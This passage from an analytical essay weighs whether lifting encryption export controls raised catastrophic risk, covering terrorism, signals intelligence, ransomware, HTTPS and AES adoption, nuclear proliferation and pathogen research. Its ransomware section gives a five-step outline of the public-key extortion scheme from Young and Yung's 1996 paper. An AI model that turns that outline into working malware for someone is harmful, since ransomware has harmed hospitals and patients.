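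Even so, the French authorities had other chances to stop it. A parliamentary inquiry found that they already knew of everyone who carried out the year's attacks in Paris, and that some were under judicial supervision (Associated Press, *French report urges for US-style counterrorism agency*, 2016). Abdelhamid Abaaoud, who led the November team, had been detected in Greece that January. The inquiry's president, Georges Fenech, said that better cooperation with Greece and Belgium would have led to his arrest (infonews.ca, *Paris attacks findings*). Fenech was a politician judging in hindsight, but the heads of France's two main intelligence services also told the inquiry that the attacks represented a "global intelligence failure" (Firstpost, *Paris terror attacks French inquiry comission recommends intelligence overhaul*). Readable messages might have made up for some of those failures, or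 the authorities might have failed to follow them up, as they did with other leads.

### Lost signals intelligence

The export controls were mainly meant to protect signals intelligence, which is what a government learns by intercepting communications, but the public record is weakest on this subject. Denning and Baugh had no access to classified cases in 1997, and they warned that any policy decision had to take those cases into account.

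The NSA could still read some encrypted communications after 2000. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme called Bullrun, through which the agency got around encryption by obtaining keys, influencing standards and gaining access to companies' products and networks. One part of this work had a budget of about $250 million a year. According to a British document from 2010, large amounts of encrypted internet data that the agencies had previously thrown away had become usable. In a 2012 strategy paper, the NSA described the period as a golden age for signals intelligence.

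Other leaked documents, published by *Der Spiegel* in 2014, show that the NSA did lose intelligence. Around 2012 it could not read some messages encrypted with PGP. Its analysts graded obstacles from "trivial" to "catastrophic", where "catastrophic" meant losing a target rather than a public disaster. They gave that grade only to combinations of tools that left them with almost no view of a target's communications or whereabouts.

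All these documents predate encryption by default on most phones and messaging services. In 2016 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, complained that Snowden's disclosures had sped up encryption's spread by seven years. A study team at the Center for Advanced Studies on Terrorism (2016) could not tell where he got the figure, though it found wide agreement that the disclosures had sped up the trend. The team expected new ways of breaking into devices to become harder and more expensive to develop. Officials disagreed about how serious the loss was. The team counted Clapper among those who thought the danger was overstated, while Comey considered it grave.

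Outsiders can't settle that disagreement because an agency that published a list of the targets it could no longer read would be telling those targets which tools to use. Even the agency can't know the value of messages it hasn't read. Phones also produced much more metadata in the same years, so an agency could lose the content of many messages and still know more than before. And agencies sometimes lose access to targets for reasons other than encryption. Between 1996 and 1998, Osama bin Laden spent nearly 40 hours on an unencrypted satellite phone while American agencies listened, but he then stopped using it.

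This loss could affect catastrophic risk more than anything in the terrorism cases, because signals intelligence also covers nuclear programmes and preparations for war. No disaster of that kind has been publicly linked to encryption, but most of the evidence would be secret, so this is less reassuring than it would be for terrorism.

### How ransomware works

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that its operator can demand money for the key. Dorothy Denning warned of a version of this in a 1994 article, recorded in Elon University's database of early internet predictions, which said that employees could use encryption to hold information for ransom. By 1999, she and Baugh had heard of a few insiders who had tried this, but none who had succeeded.

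Unlike an insider, a stranger who attacks over a network with an ordinary cipher risks exposing the key. The same key locks and unlocks the files, and the attacker's program has to contain it or create it on the victim's computer. Joseph Popp's AIDS Trojan of 1989, which he mailed on about 20,000 floppy disks, had this weakness. Analysts studied the program, worked out how to undo the damage, and gave the remedy to other victims.

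In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung published a solution, in a paper called *Cryptovirology* that was meant as a warning. It uses the pair of keys in public-key encryption:

1. The attacker creates a public key and a private key, puts the public key in the malicious program and keeps the private key.
2. On the victim's computer, the program generates a random file key and uses it with a fast ordinary cipher to encrypt the files.
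3. The program encrypts the file key with the attacker's public key, then erases the unencrypted file key and the original files.
4. The victim sends the attacker the encrypted file key along with the payment.
5. The attacker unlocks the file key with the private key and sends it back.

Anyone who analyzes the program finds only the public key, which can encrypt file keys but can't decrypt them. The private key needed to decrypt them stays with the attacker. Each victim can have a different file key, so a victim who pays can't use theirs to recover anyone else's files. Without paying, a victim can recover files only from a backup, through a programming mistake in the ransomware, or with a copy of the file key that the program failed to erase.

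### Payments and deaths

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023, $890 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. These are minimum figures, because the company can count only payments to accounts it has linked to ransomware. It often raises its estimates later, as it did for 2024, which it first put at $814 million.

Ransoms are also a small part of the damage. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of about $22 million and put the total cost of the attack that year at roughly $3 billion.

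Ransomware attacks on hospitals have very probably killed people, but this is hard to show for any one patient. In 2020 an attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf forced an ambulance to take a critically ill woman to another city, and she died. Prosecutors decided against a homicide case because they could not establish that the delay had caused her death. After a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which ran blood tests for London hospitals, King's College Hospital found that a long wait for a test result was one of several factors in a patient's death.

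In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, from 2016 to 2021. They compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with similar patients at other times and in hospitals that had not been attacked. The estimate leaves out younger patients and other countries, so the full toll is higher. It would have to be thousands of times higher to approach a catastrophe as defined here, though attacks that disabled many hospitals during an epidemic could do much more harm than the same attacks spread over six years.

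### Whether export controls could have stopped ransomware

Export controls probably could not have prevented ransomware, even though it is the best candidate for a harm they might have prevented. Ransomware depends on strong public-key encryption more directly than terrorism ever did, but RSA had been in print since 1977, and Young and Yung described the attack while the controls were still in force. An extortionist needs only a small amount of code and would ignore licensing rules. Many ransomware gangs operate from Russia and neighbouring countries, whose programmers could write that code from published research.

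Limits on key length would not have helped either, because the attacker chooses the length. The operators of Gpcode, an early ransomware family, started with short keys that the Russian security company Kaspersky broke. They moved to a 660-bit RSA key in 2006, which Kaspersky also defeated, and to a 1,024-bit key in 2008, which it could not factor.

Continued controls on encryption might have made ransomware slightly harder to write. CryptoLocker, which set the pattern for modern ransomware in 2013, used the encryption functions built into Windows. Without them, its programmers would have had to include their own, and less careful criminals would have made more mistakes that victims could exploit. But this modest gain would have meant weaker encryption in every legitimate Windows program.

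The timing also suggests that a lack of encryption was not what had held ransomware back. The complete method had been public for 17 years when CryptoLocker appeared, and American companies had been free to export strong encryption for 13. Popp had asked his victims to mail money to a post office box in Panama, and later extortionists used prepaid vouchers and similar methods that were awkward for large sums. Bitcoin, which began in 2009, let victims send any amount to a stranger abroad without going through a bank that could refuse the payment. The Independent had published an early warning that anonymous digital cash, combined with strong encryption, would help money launderers and kidnappers. Bitcoin is less anonymous than that warning assumed, since every payment is public, but it was anonymous enough for criminals whose own governments would not arrest them.

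Export controls would not have stopped Bitcoin either, because they were aimed at secrecy and Bitcoin uses digital signatures to prove who owns the money. Many ransomware gangs now also steal data and threaten to publish it, which works without encrypting anything. WannaCry, the worst outbreak of 2017, spread so fast because of a leaked hacking tool, not because encryption was widely available.

### What a quiet record can prove

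Nobody has publicly attributed a catastrophe to encryption in the 26 years since January 2000. To see how much this proves, suppose that the chance of such an event is the same each year, *p*, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of 26 quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁶. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so long a quiet run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

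(1 − *p*)²⁶ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/26) ≈ 0.11

The earlier limit of 11 per cent a year comes from this. A far lower risk would make the same run of years without such an event much less surprising.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of 26 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 77% |
| 3% | 45% |
| 11% | 5% |

The history rules out very high annual risks but hardly distinguishes between moderate and low ones. Someone who started out thinking that annual risks of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent were equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about 56 to 44. It would take almost 300 years without a catastrophe to bring the upper bound down to 1 per cent a year.

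The assumption of constant risk is also doubtful, because encryption became the default long after its export became legal. If the relevant period began when WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption in April 2016, about ten years have passed without a catastrophe, and the upper bound rises to 26 per cent a year. This does not suggest that the true risk is anywhere near these limits. The individual cases give reason to think it is low, because attackers made mistakes and the authorities usually had other leads.

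The count of zero also depends on what it means to attribute an attack to encryption. Any large attack has many necessary causes, including money, recruits, weapons and failures by the police. Suppose a plot has a 70 per cent chance of success if its members use encryption and 50 per cent if the police can read their messages. If it succeeds, encryption accounts for 20 of those 70 points, or about 29 per cent of the blame. Nobody knows the real numbers for any plot, and the chance without encryption should allow for what the plotters would have used instead, such as couriers, code words or disposable phones.

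If we count every attack whose perpetrators used encryption, we include the Paris attacks, where encryption may have made little difference. But requiring proof that readable messages would have prevented an attack would exclude almost all of them, because the proof would usually have to come from messages nobody has read. Botched attacks are in one respect more informative than quiet years, because they show what was nearly possible. Aum had the money, the chemists and the intention to kill on a huge scale while the export controls were still in force, and its poor workmanship did more to limit the deaths than any messages the authorities could read.

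## Why defenders gained so much from encryption

Thieves, spies and the people they target all eventually got strong encryption, but it helped the targets much more. This was partly because of arithmetic and partly because companies built encryption into products people already used.

### The cost of a longer key

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, demonstrated how weak DES, the government's standard cipher, had become. It had helped build a machine solely to try DES keys, with more than 37,000 search units and a cost of less than $250,000, according to its designers' account, Rambus' *DES Key Search*. EFF announced that the machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second and found the 56-bit key to a contest message in 56 hours. The search was a little lucky, since it covered only about a quarter of the possible keys and an average search covers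 half. EFF (1999) reported that in January 1999 the machine and nearly 100,000 ordinary computers together found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

A machine that tests 90 billion keys a second takes 2ⁿ / 90 billion seconds to try every key of *n* bits.

| Key length | Where it appeared | Possible keys | Time for a full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Export editions of 1990s browsers | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
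| 56 bits | DES | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | Upper limit in the 1995 escrow offer | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | Domestic browsers, later almost everywhere | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

A machine a billion times faster would still need about 120 billion years to try every 128-bit key.

A longer key adds very little work for the user. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES, scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten for a 128-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit one. The longer key therefore requires about 40 per cent more computation from the user, while it multiplies the number of keys an attacker must search by 2¹²⁸. Better design can also make stronger encryption faster. AES ran about six times as fast as triple DES, the stopgap that applied the old cipher three times, according to *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017* (Leech,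 Ferris and Scott, 2018).

The arithmetic helps anyone who wants to hide data, including criminals. It helped defenders more because far more people have data worth stealing than crimes to conceal, and because many attacks depend on reading or altering someone else's data. The arithmetic applies only if the attacker has to try keys one at a time. A mathematical shortcut or a stolen key would let the attacker avoid that search.

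### Protection that requires no effort

Most people get encryption without choosing a cipher. It comes with the browser they install or the phone they buy, and software updates can replace the cipher without their noticing.

To offer HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to it. Without one, an attacker could pose as the site and supply a different key. Getting a certificate used to take most site owners money and effort. In September 2015 a non-profit service called Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically. By late 2025 it was often issuing ten million a day, according to ISRG's *10 years* (2025), an anniversary article from the group that runs the service. ISRG (2025) also reported that the number of websites Let's Encrypt served rose from 492 million to 762 million in a year.

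Google's figures for its Chrome browser show HTTPS rising from 30–45 per cent of page visits in 2015 to 95–99 per cent around 2020, with little change since. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) also gives figures for public websites alone: about 97 per cent on Linux, 98 per cent on Windows and over 99 per cent on Android and Mac. Firefox data show a lower worldwide share of about 80 per cent, up from below 30, and an American share near 95 per cent. The two browsers have different users, and Google's public-site figures leave out private networks, where certificates are harder to get.

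The pages that remain unencrypted matter because an attacker may need only one to send a victim malicious software. Google therefore planned to make Chrome ask users for permission by default before opening an unencrypted public site, starting in October 2026. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one of these requests a week.

This growth came 15 years after the United States lifted most export controls, once others did the work for site owners and their visitors. Organizations that had to do the work themselves moved slowly. AES became a federal standard in 2001, but the private companies that Leech and colleagues surveyed first used it in their data centres in 2010 on average, and finished adopting it in 2014. More than three-quarters said the change required significant upgrades to hardware or software.

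Automatic protection helps dishonest site owners too. A fraudster can get a free certificate as easily as a bank can, so HTTPS keeps a connection private but doesn't show that the site's owner is honest.

### Public and secret design

British government researchers invented public-key encryption first, but Leech and colleagues note that the researchers' agency kept it secret. Nobody outside government could use it to protect anything until two Americans, Diffie and Hellman, rediscovered it.

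Secrecy also damaged confidence in DES. The government published the cipher's specification in 1975, invited comments and held two workshops the next year, according to *Data Encryption Standard*, a history from the US standards institute, NIST. But the NSA's unexplained role in the design left many companies suspicious.

NIST ran an open competition to choose the replacement. In September 1997 it asked for a cipher that took keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits and that anyone in the world could inspect and use for free. It received 21 entries and accepted 15, whose designers came from 12 countries. The entrants presented their ciphers at a public conference in 1998, and other cryptographers, including rival entrants, tried to break them. Some of the 15 turned out to have serious flaws. The NSA also contributed about 13 person-years of analysis, by one estimate.

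NIST narrowed the field to five finalists and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It had rated Rijndael's safety margin only "adequate" and that of three other finalists "high". Rijndael won because it was fast, needed little memory and had a simple structure that was easier to defend. These qualities mattered for security in practice because a slow cipher might never have reached cheap devices. Other governments also accepted the cipher more easily because an American agency had chosen a foreign design.

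Testing ciphers before anyone relies on them means that a flaw in a losing entry harms nobody. Users of TETRA radios, by contrast, depended on a secret cipher for years before outsiders discovered that it shortened their keys. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for software flaws suggests why scrutiny works so well on ciphers. A cipher is small and rarely changes, so defenders may be able to examine all of it. A browser has millions of lines of code, and programmers add new flaws while others look for the old ones.

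Scrutiny helps only if people act on it, and companies went on shipping the Dual_EC generator after the public warning of 2007.

### Commercial demand and its measured value

Companies wanted encryption because it let them do business at a distance with strangers. But Martin Hellman told NIST in 1992 that the market had grown more slowly than the threats to industry justified, partly because buyers were confused (Leech and Chinworth, 2001, *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Data Encryption Standard (DES) Program*). A common standard reduced the confusion, and IBM let other manufacturers use its cipher without paying royalties.

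Government rules later created some of the demand for encryption. Leech and colleagues list laws that pushed companies to encrypt health records from 1996 and bank customers' data from 1999, when the US government was still restricting exports of the same technology. Card companies added their own rules in 2004.

Two studies for NIST estimated the net benefit of its standards, with results ranging from hundreds of millions of dollars to hundreds of billions.

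| Estimate | Net benefit | Benefit per dollar of government cost |
|---|---|---|
| DES, if industry had needed three more years | $345 million | $58 |
| DES, if industry had needed six more years | $1.19 billion | $145 |
| AES, 74 survey respondents | $845 million | $29 |
| AES, all 169 respondents | $8.8 billion | $70 |
| AES, seven sectors of the economy | $250 billion | $1,976 |

The DES figures are values as of 2000, the first AES figure is as of 1996, and the other two AES figures are as of 2017. At the 7 per cent annual interest rate the AES study used, $845 million in 1996 is equivalent to about $3.5 billion in 2017.

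Leech and Chinworth first tried to estimate the savings from DES by surveying companies, but got no useful answers. They then assumed that without DES, industry would have agreed on its own standard three or six years later, and estimated what banks had saved in the meantime by handling deposits and withdrawals electronically. Bank records from 1977 to 1982 did not separate electronic transactions from paper ones, so they applied cost ratios from 1997 and 1998, which they acknowledged overstated the savings. They also credited DES with the whole saving on electronic transactions, although banks might have handled some of them without a common cipher. However, they left out credit unions and every industry except banking, which lowered the estimate.

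The AES study asked users and makers of encryption what they would have spent if NIST had not run its competition, including the costs of slower processing, incompatible products and more data breaches. Only 74 of the 169 respondents gave enough figures for a direct estimate. Leech and colleagues used those answers to predict the benefits to the other 95, then scaled the estimates up to whole sectors based on how many people the respondents' organizations employed.

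Half of the $250 billion comes from 13 respondents in health care. Their organizations employed about 0.45 per cent of the sector's workers and had estimated benefits of $555 million. Scaling those benefits up to the whole sector gives $124 billion, so a mistake by a few respondents could change the total by tens of billions. The sector groups also add up to 216 respondents, but only 169 took part, so some organizations were counted in more than one sector.

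NIST presented $250 billion as a minimum. Leech and colleagues defended this on the grounds that many respondents had left out benefits they could not quantify, and that the calculations assumed only one extra cipher in a world without AES. But cautious assumptions can't make up for such a thin sample. According to LinuxSecurity's *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, Bruce Schneier, whose company had entered one of the losing finalists, doubted that the benefits reached even billions, because he thought cryptographers would have produced alternatives. The survey provides limited support for his objection. In 19 per cent of answers, respondents predicted that industry would have agreed on another strong cipher, while in 49 per cent they expected different groups to adopt different ones.

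The estimate from the 74 respondents is the most credible of the AES figures, though it still depends on people imagining a hypothetical world. Both studies estimate the value of a common standard and provide little evidence of how much crime encryption prevented. They also don't measure the effect of lifting export controls, because Americans could have used either cipher at home even with the controls in place.

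### The change in official advice

In December 2024, after the Salt Typhoon intrusions into American telephone companies, US officials began recommending encryption, which earlier officials had tried to limit. Jeff Greene of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, told reporters that "encryption is your friend". Reuters' *US official fighting Chinese telecom intrusions urges more encryption* (2024) called this a stark break with previous government messaging. A few years earlier, FBI director Christopher Wray had called strong encryption an urgent public safety issue.

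That month, guidance for network engineers recommended end-to-end encryption of traffic wherever possible, according to Cooley's *Federal Law Enforcement Recommends Encrypted and Ephemeral Messaging* (2025). On 18 December, CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) told senior officials and politicians to "use only end-to-end encrypted communications" and named Signal as an example. The document was mainly for likely targets of foreign spies, but CyberScoop quoted Greene urging everyone to review it.

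The FBI did not go as far as Greene. According to AppleInsider, an FBI official on the same press call recommended "responsibly managed encryption". The bureau has used that phrase for encryption that lets a company hand over readable messages under a court order, which end-to-end encryption does not. So the government had not settled its old dispute, but its cyber-defence agency had decided that the danger from foreign spies justified encryption that the police could not easily get past.

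End-to-end encryption was only one of eight general recommendations in the guidance. CISA also advised people to use login methods that resist phishing (tricking someone into revealing a password), check for software updates every week and replace old phones. It told iPhone users to turn off a setting that sends an ordinary text when Apple's encrypted service is unavailable. This automatic fallback can expose a message the sender assumes is encrypted, much as old export-grade options exposed web connections.

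### Protection against catastrophe

Encryption's clearest benefit is against ordinary crime and spying. Someone listening to a café's wireless network can no longer collect card numbers and passwords from nearly every customer. To have lowered catastrophic risk, encryption would need to stop a single attacker from harming a very large number of people or disabling something a whole society depends on.

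Defenders may have gained most from encryption in securing software updates. Manufacturers sign their updates digitally, so a customer's computer can reject one that somebody has altered. Without this check, an attacker who controlled part of a network could install malicious software on every machine there that requested an update. In 2012 researchers discovered that the spying program Flame had used a forged Microsoft signature to pose as a Windows update. Its operators attacked selected targets, but a more reckless group with the same forgery could have done far wider damage.

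Export controls were aimed at secrecy, so companies could have signed their updates under the old rules. Liberalization therefore deserves little credit for the protection that signed updates provide.

The same difficulty applies to payments. Large-scale forgery of transfers between banks might make people lose confidence in the whole financial system, but banks were already using DES, and export rules had an exemption for financial products. So liberalization mainly improved security for ordinary customers and the many businesses outside banking.

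In a power station or water plant, it usually matters more that a command is genuine than that it is secret. Many older industrial control systems do not check commands at all, so anyone who reaches the internal network can issue them. Operators often protect remote access with an encrypted connection, which keeps outsiders from reading or altering the traffic but does not stop someone who has an employee's password. In December 2015, attackers used stolen logins to enter the networks of Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours.

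Attackers can also get in through a trusted supplier. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had inserted malicious code into an update of network-management software from the American company SolarWinds before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. The signature was valid, but it proved only that the update came from SolarWinds, not that it was safe. Insecure devices are another weakness, because spyware on a phone can read messages before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them.

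Encryption therefore probably reduced catastrophic risk somewhat, mainly by making it harder to attack many systems at once. An intruder who can't collect passwords from network traffic has to trick people or break into their machines. Automation can make these attacks easier, but someone is still more likely to notice them than eavesdropping. How much of this reduction came from ending export controls is much less certain, because the most critical uses were either exempt or did not depend on secrecy.

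Widespread encryption also created a shared weakness. A few methods now protect payments, software updates and remote access, so a practical way to break one of them could expose all three at once. Replacing a cipher everywhere can take more than a decade, as the move to AES did.

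## Nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and leaked hacking tools

Encryption mostly protects the people who have it, so it may be a poor guide to technologies that are dangerous mainly because they help people attack. Governments and scientists have also tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, research on dangerous pathogens and tools for breaking into computers, with very different results.

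### The nuclear states that never appeared

The physics of the atomic bomb spread quickly, but the materials did not, because plutonium comes from reactors and highly enriched uranium from large industrial plants. At first, a 1946 law made the whole American nuclear programme secret, and the government tried to buy up the world's uranium and thorium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*. The Soviet Union still got the bomb, helped by spies in the wartime American project. In August 1949 an American intelligence report put the most likely date of the first Soviet test in mid-1953, but the test took place five days later, as Yusuf (2009) recounts in *Predicting Proliferation*, a history of nuclear forecasts.

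By 1963 American leaders expected many more nuclear states. In February the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that at least eight countries might get the bomb within a decade, and perhaps many more later as it became cheaper. He listed China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. The next month Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with the weapons in the 1970s (Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton thought the number could reach 32 by 1995.

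Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Of McNamara's eight candidates, only China and Israel had the bomb within ten years. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built a few weapons and then dismantled them. The other four never built any. But SIPRI estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the nine nuclear states still had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026).

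Yusuf argues that the early forecasts were wrong because forecasters paid too much attention to technology and too little to intentions. They listed the countries that could build a bomb and often assumed those countries would want one, but many of those countries preferred to rely on American protection. The forecasts also alarmed governments into acting against the spread of nuclear weapons, which may have helped make the predictions wrong.

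### Atoms for Peace and the treaty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use, a policy called Atoms for Peace. The United States trained foreign scientists, declassified hundreds of studies and helped other countries build reactors. In 1955 it sold India ten tons of heavy water for a research reactor that Canada was supplying. That September an American adviser, Isidor Rabi, warned that without effective international controls even India would start making nuclear weapons once it had some plutonium. The nuclear device India tested in 1974 used plutonium from that reactor. Israel and Pakistan also diverted American help to military purposes.

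Atoms for Peace made bombs easier to build, but it also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and to safeguards. These are inspections and records that make it easier to catch anyone diverting nuclear material to weapons. According to the Arms Control Association article, this system helped stop military programmes in Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan.

Researchers disagree about which effect was larger. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries receiving help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear power programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He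 argues that a power programme attracts monitoring and makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions.

The two findings are compatible because Fuhrmann studied agreements and Miller studied reactors. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller's results also rest on very few cases. From 1954 to 2000, the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme was 0.17 per cent for countries with a working power reactor and 0.25 per cent for those without. If reactors under construction count too, the order reverses, to 0.51 per cent with a reactor and 0.20 per cent without. The 0.17 per cent represents one weapons programme and the 0.51 per cent represents four, so one doubtful case could change the result. Miller found no clear effect either way in his more elaborate models, but he acknowledges that they had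 limited statistical power to detect one.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections, while the recognized nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 13 statistical studies. Six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The most careful study compared members with similar non-members and estimated the yearly probability of pursuing the bomb at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members.

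This difference probably overstates the treaty's effect. A country that doesn't want the bomb loses little by signing, so members would have been less likely to pursue it even without the treaty. Researchers can adjust for wealth, alliances and rivalries, but not for intentions that a government hides.

Individual cases show that inspections are useful but limited. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret weapons programme that they had missed. The IAEA then began to look for undeclared sites as well as check declared ones. It still largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test in 2006, which suggests that it found membership an obstacle. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* concludes that the treaty at least made the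 bomb harder to build and easier to stop. That seems right, though American security guarantees and the difficulty of making the materials also limited the spread, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Would more nuclear states be safer?

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political theorist Kenneth Waltz (1981) disputed the assumption above that fewer nuclear states are better. He observed that people expected new nuclear states to do to one another what the existing ones had never done. He argued that states fight when they expect to gain more than they lose. If the victim can survive an attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons, a large conquest risks the attacker's own destruction, and a small one isn't worth the danger. He also argued that a country that can deter attack has less need to seize territory for protection, and that leaders are less likely to blunder into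 war by misjudging the other side's strength, because even a few surviving weapons can do unacceptable damage.

Waltz expected the bomb to spread slowly and thought this was fortunate, since rapid changes can be unsettling. He was not arguing for unlimited spread. His argument also depends on having someone to retaliate against, so it gives little reason to expect that a terrorist group with no territory would be deterred.

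The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that the organizations that control nuclear weapons make mistakes. He and Waltz set out their disagreement in a later book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan thought that more nuclear states would create more chances for accidents and miscalculation, and that military organizations have biases that can make deterrence fail. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

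Good evidence supports Sagan's point about organizations. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system, and screens showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Officers took several minutes to establish that the alarm was false. This happened in a rich country with more than 30 years' experience of nuclear weapons. A new nuclear state might have worse sensors, less time to decide and a small force that it feared losing.

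States may also attack a rival's nuclear programme before it produces a weapon, as Fuhrmann discusses in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. Waltz recognized this temptation, but his argument is strongest once both sides have weapons that can survive an attack.

India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to SIPRI, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Waltz's supporters can cite the restraint as evidence for his view, and Sagan's can cite the choice of targets.

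Even if Waltz is right that nuclear weapons make war less likely, they could still increase the expected harm. If they cut the chance of war between two rivals by 90% but made a war 100 times as deadly, expected deaths would rise tenfold. The number of possible rivalries also grows faster than the number of nuclear states. Nine states form 36 pairs, while 25 would form 300. Most pairs have no quarrel, so the danger would not rise in proportion, but the additional pairs are still a reason to be glad that Kennedy's forecast was wrong.

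### Dangerous pathogens

Biologists have tried to restrict experiments, publications and samples. The best-known attempt began in 1974, when leading American researchers asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that altered microbes might escape and cause cancer. The next year about 140 people, including journalists, lawyers and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume under restrictions.

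Vermeer cites a claim by Paul Berg, one of the organizers, that academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause. This can't be true of secret military work, because the Soviet Union was then building up a biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering, despite having signed a treaty banning such weapons. The feared accidents did not happen, and American officials relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience. Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to wait, but since the experiments turned out to be much safer than they had feared, it doesn't show that waiting prevented a disaster.

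Later disputes were about publishing research. In October 2005 one team published the last parts of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed perhaps 50 million people, and another reported that it had reconstructed the virus. A new federal advisory board on biosecurity supported publication because the research could help countries prepare for a pandemic. In the *New York Times*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called publication "extremely foolish" and compared the sequence to a weapon design.

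The board was more worried in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In December the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers began a voluntary pause on such work, which lasted about a year.

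A World Health Organization meeting favoured eventually publishing the papers in full, partly because nobody had a workable way to share the details only with people who needed them. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both came out in full within three months.

Fouchier also had to get an export licence from the Dutch government before sending his paper to an American journal, much as Daniel Bernstein had been told he needed a licence for his paper on encryption. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court later annulled the ruling on procedural grounds.

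Nobody is publicly known to have used the 1918 or H5N1 research in an attack. Broader forecasts of bioterrorism have not come true so far. In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress judged in *World at Risk* that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and that they were more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. No biological attack with mass casualties followed.

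This doesn't show that publication was safe, because a published paper stays available and someone may learn to use it decades later. Researchers disagree about how much the H5N1 studies benefited people watching for dangerous strains in nature. Accidents are another risk. A flu strain that reappeared in 1977 after two decades was so similar to viruses from the 1950s that it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The origin of Covid-19 remains disputed, and some intelligence agencies have favoured a laboratory accident as the explanation.

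### Why Aum's biological weapons failed

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released sarin in Tokyo, tried biological weapons first. Between 1990 and 1995 it repeatedly attempted to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax. These attacks are not known to have killed anyone, and the anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the Aum Shinrikyo sect for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security. The sect had money, buildings, people with scientific training, access to the scientific literature and years without serious police interference. But it lacked tacit skill, the practical knowledge people gain by working beside someone who already knows how to do the job. Its leaders made this worse by choosing people for loyalty as well as ability.

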